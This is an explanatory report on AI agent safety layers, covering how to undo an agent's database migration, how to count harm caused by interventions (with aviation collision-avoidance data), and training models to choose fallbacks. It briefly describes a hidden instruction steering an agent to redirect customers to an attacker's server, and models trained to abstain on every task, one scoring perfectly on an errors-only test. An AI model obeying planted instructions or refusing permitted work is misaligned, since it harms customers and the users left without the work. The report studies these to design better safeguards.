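The easiest remedy is to check as much as possible before the first step that is hard to reverse. For the database move, the layer could review all six planned steps before the agent closes access, and confirm that the agent has permission for each and enough disk space for the copy. If the layer is going to block the deletion, the firm should find out while its customers can still log in. Before step 4, the agent should also compare the number of rows in the two tables and test a sample of the copied records.

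*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, says Claude should raise concerns before a task rather than abandon it midway. It also says Claude should never treat an unhelpful response as automatically safe, and should consider how reversible a harm is. Raising concerns early makes sense when the model can foresee the problem, but some problems appear only during the work, such as a copy that fails at row six million. The advice also applies only to Claude's own decisions, so a separate classifier that blocks a call partway through a task can still cause the kind of halt that Claude would have avoided.

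For problems that appear midway through a task, a developer can declare safe stopping points in advance. When the layer triggers, it blocks the dangerous call and lets the task continue only to the next stopping point. For example, if an agent reaches its spending limit just after step 4, the layer could let it redirect the application and reopen access before ending the session.

In the original order of steps, the only good stopping points are the beginning and the end. The developer can create more by having the agent copy most of the rows while customers are still using the old database, and close access only to transfer the last few changes. The developer, rather than the agent, should also declare the stopping points, because an agent that has gone wrong could claim that it is never safe to stop. Stopping points don't help when the agent can reach the next one only by taking the step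 that triggered the safety layer. A halt action in a formal certificate, which a later section discusses, also raises the question of whether halting is safe from every state.

Access changes that expire automatically help when no one is left to clean up. The firm could set the block on customer access to expire after 30 minutes, so that customers get back in even if the agent crashes. The agent's permission to delete tables could expire at the same time, which would keep a forgotten session from deleting something the next day.

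However, a timer runs out whether or not the task is finished. If copying takes 40 minutes, customers will start changing records the agent has already copied, and the new database will be out of date before it goes live. If access reopens after the agent has deleted the old table but before it has redirected the application, customers will get errors. An expired permission can also stop the agent from reversing its own work. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that run for long periods, found none that tests whether an agent can undo its effects after its authority has lapsed.

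### Transactions

Databases have long offered transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. The database keeps the changes provisional until the program commits them, and discards them if anything goes wrong first. If the agent copied the rows and deleted the old table within one transaction, a halt partway through would leave the old table as it was.

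The database move doesn't fit into one such transaction, because it also changes the application's settings and the system that controls customer access. *Cordon* (2026) extends transactions to everything an agent does. It separates local changes, such as edits to files or settings, from external effects, such as messages and network requests. The system can roll back a local change while its transaction is still open. It must delay, audit or compensate for an external effect, because the effect may be irreversible once released.

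For an email, the agent writes the message and the system holds it until the agent has finished its other work. The system then checks that the email is authorised and based on valid information, and sends it. A halt before sending leaves only an unsent draft. The method works well for messages at the end of a task, such as telling customers that the move is complete.

A transaction works badly when the agent needs a response before it can continue. An agent that books a trip can't hold back the flight reservation until it has reserved the hotel, because it doesn't know whether a seat is available until the airline answers. Long transactions also block other users. If the agent locks the customer table for three hours so that it can undo everything, nobody else can safely change those records in the meantime.

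### Compensating actions

The usual alternative for long tasks is the saga, which lets each step take effect immediately and pairs it with a compensating action that counteracts it. If a later step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, credits the method to Garcia-Molina and Salem in 1987.

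In the database move, the compensating actions for steps 1 to 4 are to reopen access, delete the snapshot, delete the copied rows, and restore the old table from the snapshot. If the task halts after step 4, the system takes these actions in reverse order, restoring the old table first and reopening access last. Customers then return to the database they had before.

The order is essential. If the system ran the same four actions in the order of the original steps, it would reopen access to an application whose table was missing, delete the snapshot, and then delete the new copy. By the time it tried to restore the old table, no copy of the data would be left.

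*POLAR* describes two recent systems that apply sagas to language-model agents. SagaLLM, from 2025, generates the compensating actions when it constructs the workflow and runs them in reverse after a failure. STRATUS, from 2026, divides the work into short transactions and keeps a list of executed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse. STRATUS uses a single severity score to decide whether to keep or reverse each transaction. That decision can depend on where a transaction ends, because a score that counts locked-out customers would show only harm if the transaction contained only step 1.

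*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on prompting a language model to find the right compensating action and its inputs. The model could invent an action or restore the wrong table. Declaring compensating actions in advance is safer, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires such a declaration for every action with side effects. In that design, permission to take an action includes permission to compensate for it, so a safety layer that halted the database move would not then block the deletion of the half-filled copy.

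*POLAR* makes a different objection, that people can check the undo sequence in systems like SagaLLM and STRATUS only after it has run. It proposes working out the sequence beforehand from a formal description of the actions and how they relate, so that someone could notice in advance that the snapshot must be kept until the restoration is finished. However, the version *POLAR* evaluated checked proposed steps against the current state but did not simulate the full state they would lead to.

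Few systems offer any of this. *Always-On Agents* found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of its 435 works, or about 6%. According to the *Five-Plane* design's own description, rollback is where current production software falls furthest short of what the design requires. Testing is also behind. One benchmark of tool failures was unsuitable for studying side effects in the RAC work because its tasks only read data.

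### Where compensation fails

Some actions have no real compensation. If the agent has emailed ten thousand customers that their passwords no longer work, it can send a correction, but some will already have reset their passwords or called the support line. A refund returns the money from a mistaken payment, but it doesn't undo a rent payment missed in the meantime. The best protection is to run such steps only after every step that might fail.

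A compensating action can also fail. If each one works 99% of the time, all four in the example work about 96% of the time. In the other 4%, the system halts partway through undoing the task. Retrying helps if repeating the action does no extra harm. It is safe to reopen access twice, but not to issue a refund twice. *Always-On Agents* describes a related failure after restarts, in which an agent repeats a step with irreversible effects because its records don't show that the step was already taken. Each action therefore needs a lasting record outside the agent's session, which the system checks before it repeats or reverses anything.

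Compensation gets harder as time passes and other people act. Once the agent has reopened access, customers place new orders, and if the firm restores the snapshot an hour later, it loses an hour of orders. Other agents may also have changed the same systems, and *Five-Plane* acknowledges that undoing one agent's work can then mean coordinating with all of them.

Undoing everything can also destroy evidence. If an attacker steered the agent, investigators need the logs and the altered files to find out what else the attacker reached. For this reason, HarnessRisk counts preserving evidence as part of recovery. A system that automatically restores the old state should first save a copy of the altered one.

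### Finish, halt or undo?

Sometimes the agent's remaining steps are themselves harmful. Suppose a hidden instruction has led the agent to redirect the firm's application to an attacker's server in step 5. Letting it finish to avoid an outage would expose every customer who logs in to the attacker. The safety layer should halt the agent immediately, and the closed access that caused problems in the other examples would protect customers here.

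It is rarely certain which case the layer is in, so the decision depends on probabilities and costs. Suppose the agent has just deleted the old table, and an engineer would need three hours to sort out the halted move. If an outage costs the firm $2,000 an hour, halting costs $6,000. If a malicious redirect would cost $500,000, finishing is cheaper on average only when the probability of a redirect is below 1.2%.

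If the system could reliably restore the old database and reopen access in ten minutes, intervening would cost about $330, and letting the task finish would be cheaper only when the probability was below about 0.07%. The firm could then tolerate many more false triggers. Without a reliable undo, it has to accept either more outages or more risk from letting suspicious tasks continue.

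## How should the harm an intervention causes be counted?

The harm that interventions cause belongs in the same total as the harm they prevent. To calculate that total, an analyst considers every situation in which the safety layer could intervene, once with the layer and once without it, and records whether anyone comes to harm each time. The count must include harmless situations, where false triggers happen, as well as dangers that the monitor misses.

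| | Harm without the layer | No harm without the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Harm with the layer | Unresolved (*U*) | Induced (*I*) |
| No harm with the layer | Averted (*A*) | No harm either way |

If *U*, *I* and *A* are the probabilities of these outcomes, the probability of harm is *U* + *I* with the layer and *U* + *A* without it. The change in risk is (*U* + *I*) − (*U* + *A*) = *I* − *A*, so the layer reduces risk only if it averts more harm than it induces. The risk ratio is (*U* + *I*)/(*U* + *A*), which is below 1 when the layer reduces risk.

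The risk ratio alone can hide the crashes a layer causes. Suppose 100 crashes would happen without any layer. Layer X prevents 90 of them and causes none, while layer Y prevents 99 and causes nine. Both leave ten crashes, a risk ratio of 0.1, but nine of the ten crashes with layer Y would not have happened without it. Improving layer X means catching more dangers, while improving layer Y means reducing false triggers or making the fallback action gentler.

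### How aviation counts

Aviation has counted this way since the 1980s. Large airliners carry a collision avoidance system, usually the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and tells the pilots to climb or descend when it predicts a collision. The pilots carry out the manoeuvre, so TCAS does not override them, but a bad instruction can still cause a collision. ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, acknowledged that such systems may cause some collisions and fail to prevent others. It made them mandatory because it expected them to reduce the overall risk.

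Mid-air collisions are too rare to count directly, so analysts count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field.

In *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009) simulated 500,000 encounters, running each one with and without TCAS. They drew the encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic based on 24 million flight hours of radar data. Simulated pilots who obeyed a TCAS instruction waited five seconds and then accelerated at a quarter of *g* towards the recommended rate of climb or descent. Without TCAS, about three encounters in 1,000 ended in a near collision.

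When both aircraft had TCAS and both pilots obeyed it, the risk ratio was 0.0159, of which 0.0031 was induced. When one pilot ignored the instructions, the ratio rose to 0.0961 and the induced part rose almost 14-fold, to 0.0427. The two systems coordinate their instructions so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. If one pilot does something else, the pilot who obeys may fly into the other aircraft's path.

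In July 2002 a Boeing 757 and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided over Überlingen, Germany, 600 feet below the Boeing's cleared altitude. The Boeing's crew had descended to follow a TCAS instruction. A technical note by RVS, a research group in Bielefeld, concludes that the accident would not have happened if neither aircraft had carried TCAS, which makes it induced harm. Espindle and colleagues add that TCAS failed to reverse its first instruction when a reversal might have prompted the crews to avoid each other. Version 7.1 of TCAS was partly a response to that failure.

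The risk ratio depends heavily on the traffic and on how pilots behave. *ACAS safety studies* (Carpenter, 2004), a review for Europe's air traffic organisation, compares estimates from two decades, including the figures an ICAO panel agreed in 1993 and those from the ACASA project's *Studies on the Safety of ACAS in Europe* (2002). For ACASA, each unresolved part below is the total minus the induced part.

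| Estimate | Unresolved | Induced | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO panel, one aircraft equipped | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| ACASA, one aircraft equipped | 0.092 | 0.137 | 0.229 |
| ACASA, both aircraft equipped | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| ACASA, all European traffic | 0.254 | 0.045 | 0.299 |
| Espindle and colleagues, both pilots obey | 0.0128 | 0.0031 | 0.0159 |
| Espindle and colleagues, one pilot ignores TCAS | 0.0534 | 0.0427 | 0.0961 |

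ACASA found that when only one aircraft had the system, it prevented 91% of the collisions that would otherwise have happened but caused 60% of those that remained. A good safety layer can easily produce such a result, because it prevents most of the harm from other causes. Causing a high share of the remaining harm is therefore weak evidence against a layer, but it does show where engineers should look for improvements.

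The estimate for all European traffic includes aircraft without the system and pilots who ignore it. Both raise the total ratio but lower the induced part, because an instruction can't cause a collision unless a pilot follows it. ACASA assumed 30 collisions per billion flying hours without the system. At that rate, the system would avert about 22, leave about eight unresolved and induce 1.35, so it would prevent about 17 collisions for each one it caused.

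### What the aviation standard requires

ICAO's standard from 1997 limits the total risk ratio in three situations, all of which assume that the pilot of the first aircraft obeys the system:

- 0.18 when the other aircraft has no collision avoidance system
- 0.32 when the other aircraft has one but its pilot does not respond
- 0.04 when the other aircraft has one and its pilot responds.

The European figure of 0.229 for an unequipped second aircraft exceeds the 0.18 limit. But that limit applies to a standard set of simulated encounters, and ACASA used a different model, fitted to European radar recordings.

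None of the limits applies to induced harm separately. An ICAO panel had earlier set separate limits for unresolved and induced collisions, but dropped them in 1993 because the results depended on how controllers managed the airspace as well as on the equipment. Carpenter adds that the equipment never met those limits. The limits that replaced them were roughly what TCAS version 7 already achieved, with a small margin. They stop a new design from performing much worse than that version, but they were not based on any judgement of how many induced collisions are acceptable.

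Engineers can still use the induced part to find faults. *Estimating See and Be Seen Performance with an Airborne Visual Acquisition Model* (2023), a study of how well pilots avoid aircraft they can see, treats some induced near collisions as normal but takes a large number as a sign that the avoidance logic creates a hazard in particular conditions.

The same accounting can be used to compare a safety layer with its predecessor. Espindle and colleagues estimated that, if both pilots followed its instructions, upgrading TCAS from version 7.0 to 7.1 would prevent 11.8 near collisions per billion flight hours and cause 0.67. ICAO's *Proposals for the amendment of Annex 10, Volume IV* (2020) reported that in simulations, TCAS's successor, ACAS Xa, had about 20% fewer near collisions than TCAS 7.1 and fewer unnecessary alerts.

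Aviation analysts track unnecessary alerts separately from the risk ratio, because pilots who get too many may grow tired or stop trusting the system. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories* (2022) found in simulations that adding instructions to change speed lowered the risk ratio slightly but increased alerts significantly. Judged by the ratio alone, the change is an improvement, but the simulations can't show whether pilots would start ignoring the alerts, which would raise the ratio again.

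### A count per million kilometres

Applying the same method to emergency braking shows how much false triggers can matter. The numbers are invented. Without the safety layer, a fleet of cars has ten frontal crashes per million kilometres. The layer detects eight of the ten threats and prevents 7.2 of the crashes. In 5% of those 7.2 cases, the car behind hits the braking car. The layer also brakes 50 times when there is no danger, and each time there is a 2% chance that the car behind crashes into the braking car.

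| | Crashes per million km |
|---|---|
| Frontal crashes that still happen | 2.80 |
| Struck from behind after preventing a frontal crash | 0.36 |
| Struck from behind after a false trigger | 1.00 |
| Total with the layer | 4.16 |
| Total without the layer | 10.00 |

The risk ratio is 0.42. An analyst who assumed that braking causes no harm would count only the 2.8 remaining frontal crashes and report 0.28. The layer is well worth having at either ratio, but the true number of crashes is almost 50% higher than the analyst's count.

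In terms of the four outcomes, the layer averts 6.84 crashes (7.2 minus 0.36), induces one, and leaves 3.16 unresolved. These include the 0.36 rear-end crashes that follow a correct trigger. On net, there are 5.84 fewer crashes (6.84 minus 1).

Each false trigger adds 0.02 crashes, so the benefit vanishes at 6.84/0.02 = 342 false triggers per million kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would then experience about five a year, compared with one every 16 months at the original rate. The added crashes would cancel the layer's benefit across the fleet, even though each driver would rarely be hit and might not find five false triggers a year alarming.

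The benefit can also vanish without any change in the layer. Suppose better driving software reduces the ten crashes to one, while the layer still brakes falsely 50 times. If the layer handles real threats as well as before, 0.316 crashes remain from those encounters, and the false triggers add one. The risk ratio is now 1.32, so the fleet would be safer without the layer. In this example, the layer causes more crashes than it prevents once the crash rate without it falls below about 1.5 per million kilometres.

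Carpenter made the same point about aircraft, arguing that an absolutely safe airspace would not need collision avoidance and might be better off without it. Induced collisions come from encounters in which nobody was in danger, so making dangerous encounters rarer does not reduce the number of induced collisions. He added that nobody had yet identified an airspace in which the system was not expected to help.

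### When to intervene

The same quantities give a rule for a single decision. Let *p* be the probability that the threat is real, *L* the harm if it is real and the layer does nothing, *c* the expected harm from the intervention itself, and *r* the share of *L* that remains despite the intervention. Doing nothing has an expected harm of *pL*. Intervening has an expected harm of *c* + *rpL*. Intervening is better when

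*c* + *rpL* < *pL*, or *p* > *c*/(*L*(1 − *r*)).

If a crash counts as 100 units of harm, and an intervention causes 2 units on average and leaves 10% of the crash's harm, the threshold is 2/90, or about 2.2%. The layer should brake even if it is wrong 40 times for every time it is right. The 1.2% threshold in the database example from the previous section comes from the same formula, with *L* = $500,000, *c* = $6,000 and *r* = 0.

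These numbers also match the fleet, where a false trigger has a 2% chance of causing a crash and braking fails to prevent 10% of the frontal crashes it responds to. The layer breaks even when eight of its 350 triggers, or 2.3%, are correct. This is slightly above 2.2% because braking for a real threat causes a rear-end crash more often than braking for a false one.

With 50 false triggers, 14% of the fleet's triggers are correct, comfortably above the threshold, but that figure averages over all kinds of trigger. If shadows under bridges cause 40 of the false triggers and almost no correct ones, the layer should ignore them. Ignoring them would prevent 0.8 crashes and lower the risk ratio from 0.42 to 0.34. A layer can pass the overall test while many of its interventions do more harm than good, so designers should check each kind of trigger against the threshold.

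The threshold also depends on how much harm the intervention can still prevent. If braking starts so late that 95% of the harm remains, the threshold rises to 40%. If 98% remains, braking is only just justified even when the threat is certain. A late trigger therefore needs stronger evidence than an early one, though better evidence is usually available by then.

A safety layer with several fallback actions can compare the expected harm of each. Suppose gentle braking causes only 0.2 units of harm but leaves 40% of the harm it is meant to prevent.

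| Probability that the threat is real | Do nothing | Brake gently | Brake fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.24 | 2.01 |
| 1% | 1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 20 | 8.2 | 4 |

Doing nothing is best when the probability is below about 0.33%, gentle braking is best between 0.33% and 6%, and full braking is best above 6%. At 1%, gentle braking is a false trigger 99 times out of 100 but still reduces the expected harm by 40%. Frequent mild interventions can therefore be better than rare severe ones, as long as the mild ones are nearly harmless. If gentle braking itself caused 1 unit of harm instead of 0.2, doing nothing would be better at 1%.

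The formula treats each decision in isolation, but waiting half a second may give the layer more information, and braking now may require it to act again later. The next section covers sequences of decisions.

### Training a model to choose the fallback

A designer can also try to train the system itself to choose between acting and falling back. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on three kinds of task using reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earns a reward. Success earned 1, an error 0, and a safe fallback a value in between, *f*.

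In theory, a model maximises its reward by attempting a task when its chance of success exceeds *f* and falling back otherwise. In practice, the choice of *f* often led the model to attempt every task or none. The clearest results come from a maze game played by a small neural network rather than a language model. The network could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or retreat to a safe square that was much easier to reach. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error.

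| Fallback reward *f* | Result of standard training in the maze |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | Falling back almost disappeared |
| 0.2 | Some success, but progress soon stalled |
| Every tested value from 0.3 up | The player always fell back |

The collapse happens because the model is still bad at the task early in training. If it succeeds 20% of the time and falling back earns 0.4, falling back is the better choice at that point, so training makes it more common. But a model that almost always falls back gets almost no practice at the task. Arora and colleagues prove that under standard training the learning signal shrinks towards zero as one outcome becomes nearly certain, so the model gets stuck even if it could have learned to solve the maze.

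Language models also collapsed. One with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on maths problems with *f* = 0.4, ended up abstaining every time. In Minesweeper, the fallback was to avoid mines without clearing the board. A larger model trained on the game with *f* = 0.5 never won, but it made no errors, so an evaluation that counted only errors would have given it a perfect score.

Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with (1 − *f*) log P(success) + *f* log P(no error). The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so training strongly pushes a model that never succeeds to start trying again. In Minesweeper with *f* = 0.5, a model trained this way won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%, compared with 67.4% and 17.0% for a model trained without a fallback reward.

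On problems from AIME, a difficult maths competition, a model instructed to be cautious gave wrong answers 8.9% of the time. When instructed to always attempt an answer, the same model was wrong 79.1% of the time. Caution lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. Together, these figures imply that the cautious model abstained on roughly three quarters of the problems. That is a good trade if somebody else can solve those problems, but a much worse one if abstaining leaves a customer locked out of an account.

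The intervention rule shows how a designer might choose *f*. If an error does 100 units of harm, a fallback does 2 and success does none, then on a scale from 0 for an error to 1 for success, *f* should be 0.98. The model should then attempt a task only if it is more than 98% likely to succeed. But standard training collapsed in the maze at 0.3, so a designer who set *f* from the true harms could easily get a model that never attempts anything. The new method did well in the maths experiments at values up to 0.8, still short of 0.98.

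In these experiments, Arora and colleagues also assume that falling back always works and always has the same value. They did not test coding agents or long tasks, and they acknowledge that a suitable fallback can be hard to specify. In the database move from the previous section, stopping before the first step would need a very different reward from stopping after the old table is gone.

### Severity

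So far every crash has counted equally, but crashes differ in severity. If *h*₁ is the amount of harm with the layer and *h*₀ the amount without it, the smaller of the two is unresolved harm. The difference between them is averted harm if *h*₀ is larger and induced harm if *h*₁ is larger. The formulas for the change in risk and the risk ratio still hold, with expected amounts of harm in place of probabilities.

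Weighting harm by severity deals with cases that a simple count handles badly. In the earlier braking example, automatic braking might replace a collision at 25 metres per second with one at 13.5. A simple count treats the harm as unresolved, but if severity rises with the square of the impact speed, the layer has averted 71% of it. Severity weights also capture induced harm after a correct trigger, such as when a car brakes for an obstacle that would only have scratched it and a motorcyclist behind it dies.

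In the fleet example, giving each frontal crash three times the weight of a crash from behind lowers the risk ratio from 0.42 to 0.33. If crashes from behind are three times as severe as frontal ones, perhaps because many involve motorcyclists, the ratio is 0.69. The layer stops being beneficial when crashes from behind are about 5.3 times as severe as frontal ones. People disagree about how many broken arms are as bad as one death, so it is more informative to report this break-even weight than a single ratio that obscures the choice of weights.

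Any weighting leaves out harm that the analyst never recorded. The ACASA project assessed safety only as the prevention of mid-air collisions, so a passenger injured in an abrupt climb would not have counted. In a comment published by EASA, the European aviation regulator, Boeing argued that the "level off" instruction in TCAS 7.1 could lead to needlessly aggressive manoeuvres and so increase the risk of injury. Boeing was not a neutral party, since it also objected to the cost of the upgrade, but a collision ratio cannot show whether it was right because the ratio excludes such injuries. For robotaxis, the corresponding omission is delays to fire engines, which Koopman and Widen want companies to count.

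### Harm to people who did not choose the system

Counting by encounter can also hide who gets hurt. Suppose each frontal crash in the fleet example would injure a pedestrian and each crash from behind would injure the following driver. In a count by person, the layer averts 7.2 injuries, induces 1.36 and leaves 2.8 unresolved. Induced and unresolved injuries still total 4.16, but induced harm is 36% higher than in the count by encounter, because the 0.36 following drivers hurt after a correct trigger would have been unharmed without the layer. The count by person is better for judging fairness because it doesn't offset one person's injury against another's rescue.

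Aviation has struggled to count harm to bystanders. Most of the safety studies that Carpenter reviewed simulate only two aircraft, so they can't show whether a climb away from one aircraft leads to a collision with another. ACASA tried to estimate this risk from radar recordings and reports of real incidents, but only two encounters provided useful evidence. They suggested a rate below 15 induced collisions per billion flying hours. This limit is very loose, because it is half the collision rate that ACASA assumed without a collision avoidance system. If the true rate were close to this limit, the overall risk ratio would rise from 0.30 to about 0.80.

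Carpenter expects the true figure to be far lower, because such encounters are rare and the system would also respond to the third aircraft. Espindle and colleagues found some support for this when they replayed real encounters near Boston with the surrounding traffic included. The change to "level off" instructions triggered no additional warnings involving third aircraft, but the team could reproduce only about a quarter of the encounters.

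Even if all the harm is counted, people can disagree about whether an injury the layer causes should weigh the same as one it prevents. The case for equal weight is that the person the layer saves matters as much as the person it hurts, and that any other weighting leads to more injuries overall. If the harm caused by the layer counted triple, the intervention threshold would rise from 2.2% to 6.7%. At a 5% chance of a real threat, the layer would then not brake, and the expected harm would be 5 units instead of 2.5.

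ICAO's standard gives equal weight to the harm an intervention causes and the harm it fails to prevent, since it limits only their sum. Equal weighting is easier to defend when the people at risk also benefit, as airline passengers mostly do. Motorcyclists behind a robotaxi get little from its emergency braking, did not agree to it, and are more likely than car drivers to die if they hit the robotaxi. Many people also think causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one. The F-16 designers ranked "do no harm" above avoiding collisions, though they were protecting pilots who could usually save themselves.

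Averted harm is harder to verify than induced harm. A rear-end crash leaves a damaged car and perhaps an injured driver, whereas a prevented crash has to be inferred, often from the manufacturer's own model. This is a good reason to be sceptical of a company's figure for averted harm, and the estimate of how many crashes the layer prevented, which a later section covers, should reflect the uncertainty. It does not justify giving induced harm more weight, because a pedestrian's injury matters no less when its prevention is hard to verify.

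The pedestrian in front did not choose the system either, which also weakens the argument from consent. Giving extra weight to all induced harm would protect the following driver by putting the pedestrian at greater risk. Equal weights are therefore the better default for the total, but the analyst should also report a separate risk ratio for each group the layer affects. If motorcyclists have 0.1 crashes with these cars per million kilometres without the layer and 0.3 with it, their ratio is 3, even though the overall ratio is 0.42.

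A regulator could require every group's ratio to stay below 1. The manufacturer might meet that requirement cheaply with the rear-facing sensors and staged braking described earlier. But if preventing the 0.2 additional motorcycle crashes required braking so gently that the cars hit 0.5 more pedestrians, the rule would leave more people injured. It would then be better to keep the hard braking and make the manufacturer compensate injured riders.

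## Do formal guarantees cover the harm done by the fallback?

A formal guarantee covers harm done by the fallback only if its definition of failure includes that harm and its proof allows for the chance that the fallback causes it. Several published proofs instead assume that the fallback is harmless, or establish a different property, such as that the fallback eventually reaches a goal.

These proofs concern an agent wrapped in a safety layer. The agent is whatever proposes the actions, from a robot's planning software to a language model. Someone who calls the wrapped agent safe may be making any of three claims:

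- It is no more likely to cause harm than the agent alone.
- It is no more likely to cause harm than the fallback alone, running all the time.
- Its probability of causing harm is below a fixed number.

Suppose the agent alone causes harm in 4% of runs, the fallback alone in 2% and the wrapped agent in 3%. In this example, the layer makes the agent safer, with a risk ratio of 0.75. But running the fallback all the time would be safer still, and the wrapped agent exceeds a 1% limit on harm.

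| Agent alone | Fallback alone | Wrapped agent | No worse than the agent? | No worse than the fallback? | Below 1%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2% | 3% | Yes | No | No |
| 4% | 2% | 1.5% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 4% | 0.5% | 0.8% | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.4% | 2% | 0.9% | No | Yes | Yes |

The wrapped agent can do better than either the agent or the fallback alone, as it does at 1.5%, because the two may be good at different things. In the bottom row, the most worrying case, the layer more than doubles the harm, but a regulator who checked only the fixed limit would approve it.

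The comparison with the fallback alone matters most when the fallback could do the whole job, like an older controller that a company is replacing. It matters less when the fallback is to stop, because a robotaxi that stays parked can't transport passengers.

### Adding up repeated interventions

The previous section compared a single encounter with and without the layer. In a longer run, each intervention also changes later situations. The performance difference lemma, an identity from reinforcement learning, accounts for these effects.

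Imagine a switch that turns the layer off after a set number of decisions. Set to zero, it leaves the agent alone. Set to the length of the run, it gives the fully wrapped agent. Now compare a setting of three with a setting of four. The two systems behave identically up to the fourth decision. If the layer doesn't intervene there, nothing changes. If it does, one system takes the fallback action and the other takes the agent's own action, and from then on the agent acts alone in both. Adding up these differences over every setting gives the whole effect of the layer:

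harm with the layer − harm without it = E[ Σ ( *Q*(*s*, *f*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) ) ]

The sum covers the interventions in one run of the wrapped agent, and E is the average over runs. For each intervention, *s* is the situation, *a* is the action the agent proposed, and *f* is the fallback action. *Q*(*s*, *x*) is the probability of harm if the system takes action *x* in situation *s* and the agent then acts alone for the rest of the run.

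For example, take the agent that causes harm in 4% of runs. Suppose the layer intervenes once every five runs on average. When it intervenes, the agent's own action would have led to harm 12% of the time, and the fallback action leads to harm 7% of the time. The layer changes the harm rate by 0.2 × (0.07 − 0.12) = −0.01, so the wrapped agent causes harm in 3% of runs.

*Q*(*s*, *f*) includes any harm the fallback does directly, such as a rear-end collision. It also includes the original danger if the fallback fails to remove it, and the effects of whatever the agent does after it resumes control. A layer that brakes for half a second and then returns control to software that still hasn't detected the pedestrian may hardly reduce the risk.

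The identity assumes that the agent follows the same rule with or without the layer. An F-16 pilot who flies more aggressively because the aircraft has a collision avoidance system violates this assumption. The situation also has to include anything the agent remembers, such as a refused command.

If the layer intervenes only where the fallback action is no more harmful than the agent's, every term in the sum is zero or negative, so the layer can't raise total harm, however often it intervenes. This holds even if the fallback is itself unsafe.

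Many layers decide whether to intervene by looking only at the risk of the proposed action. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) describes Recovery RL, which switches to a recovery policy when the estimated risk of the proposed action exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 5%, such a rule would override an action that carries a 10% risk even if the recovery policy carried a 15% risk. The paper also describes SAILR, which compares the two options and overrides the proposed action only if its estimated cost is sufficiently higher.

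In this comparison, it is also better to treat a complete manoeuvre, such as pulling over, as one fallback action. Pulling over takes many steps, and making a single step of a lane change before the agent resumes control may be worse than not intervening. A layer that judged each step separately might therefore never start a manoeuvre that would reduce the risk if completed.

### Small errors add up

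The layer can only estimate these probabilities. If its estimate of the difference can be wrong by up to *e*, it may intervene where the fallback is worse by as much as *e*. The total increase in harm is then at most *e* times the expected number of interventions.

With five interventions per run and an error of 0.001 each, the failure risk can rise by up to 0.005. An agent that fails in 0.4% of runs could therefore fail in 0.9% once wrapped, as in the bottom row of the table. This possible increase is larger than the risk the layer was meant to reduce. To guarantee that the layer adds no more than a tenth to this agent's risk, its error would have to be below 0.00008 per intervention.

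This is the worst case, since errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, though not reliably. The layer intervenes when its estimate favours the fallback, so estimates that are too favourable to the fallback are overrepresented among its interventions.

A safety margin solves the problem if the designer knows the largest possible error, *e*, in the layer's estimate of how much better the fallback is. A layer that intervenes only when the fallback looks better by at least *e* can't raise total harm. But it misses some interventions whose true benefit is less than 2*e*, and for an agent that rarely fails, those may be most of the useful ones.

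### Inheriting a property from the fallback

We can compare the wrapped agent with the fallback alone by reversing the argument. We start with the fallback making every decision, then let the agent take over some of them. Each decision the layer leaves to the agent contributes a term that compares the agent's action with the fallback's, assuming the fallback continues afterwards. A layer meant to do no worse than its fallback must therefore check the actions it allows as well as those it blocks.

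Run-time assurance is the special case in which the fallback could still keep the machine safe after every action the layer allows, so every term, and therefore the total harm, is zero.

The CALF wrapper also inherits a property from its fallback, in this case reaching a goal rather than avoiding harm. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues, 2025) introduced it, and Malaniya and colleagues substantially revised the analysis in 2026. The wrapper combines a trained agent with a fallback controller that reliably reaches the goal, perhaps slowly. It chooses between them using the agent's critic, a learned estimate of future reward. The agent acts if the critic's value exceeds the best value recorded so far by a set amount. If it doesn't, the agent may still act, with a probability that shrinks over time. Otherwise, the fallback acts.

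The theorem assumes that the fallback eventually reaches the goal with probability at least 1 − ε from every starting state, and concludes that the wrapped agent does too. The proof shows that the agent acts only finitely many times, after which the fallback acts alone. If the critic's value starts at −100, can't exceed 0 and must rise by 0.5 each time the agent gets control, the agent can get control this way at most 200 times. The agent can also get control at random, but only finitely many times, because the probabilities have a finite sum.

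The theorem assumes that the fallback can reach the goal from every starting state. If the agent can wreck the robot, this assumption is false, because no controller can reach the goal from the wreck. A fallback that hits a bystander on the way to the goal still satisfies the assumption. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the harm done by either the agent or the fallback.

The 2025 abstract contrasted the wrapper with methods that lack "rigorous safety assurances". It also claimed that the analysis proved the wrapper preserves or improves the agent's performance, but neither theorem covers this. The 2026 version drops the performance claim and states that the wrapper does not detect or prevent constraint violations.

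The 2026 experiments show that a guarantee of eventual success can be of little use in a short run. Malaniya and colleagues tested agents at three levels of training on four simulated tasks, using six settings that ranged from cautious to very trusting of the agent, with 100 trials each. With the two most cautious settings, the system reached the goal in every trial. When the task was to balance a pendulum upright, the fallback alone also succeeded every time, but the wrapped system succeeded in only 2% of trials with the weakest agent and the most trusting setting. The theorem still applies to that setting, but its schedule gives the agent about 1,900 random turns on average before the fallback takes over for good, and each trial lasted only 200 steps.

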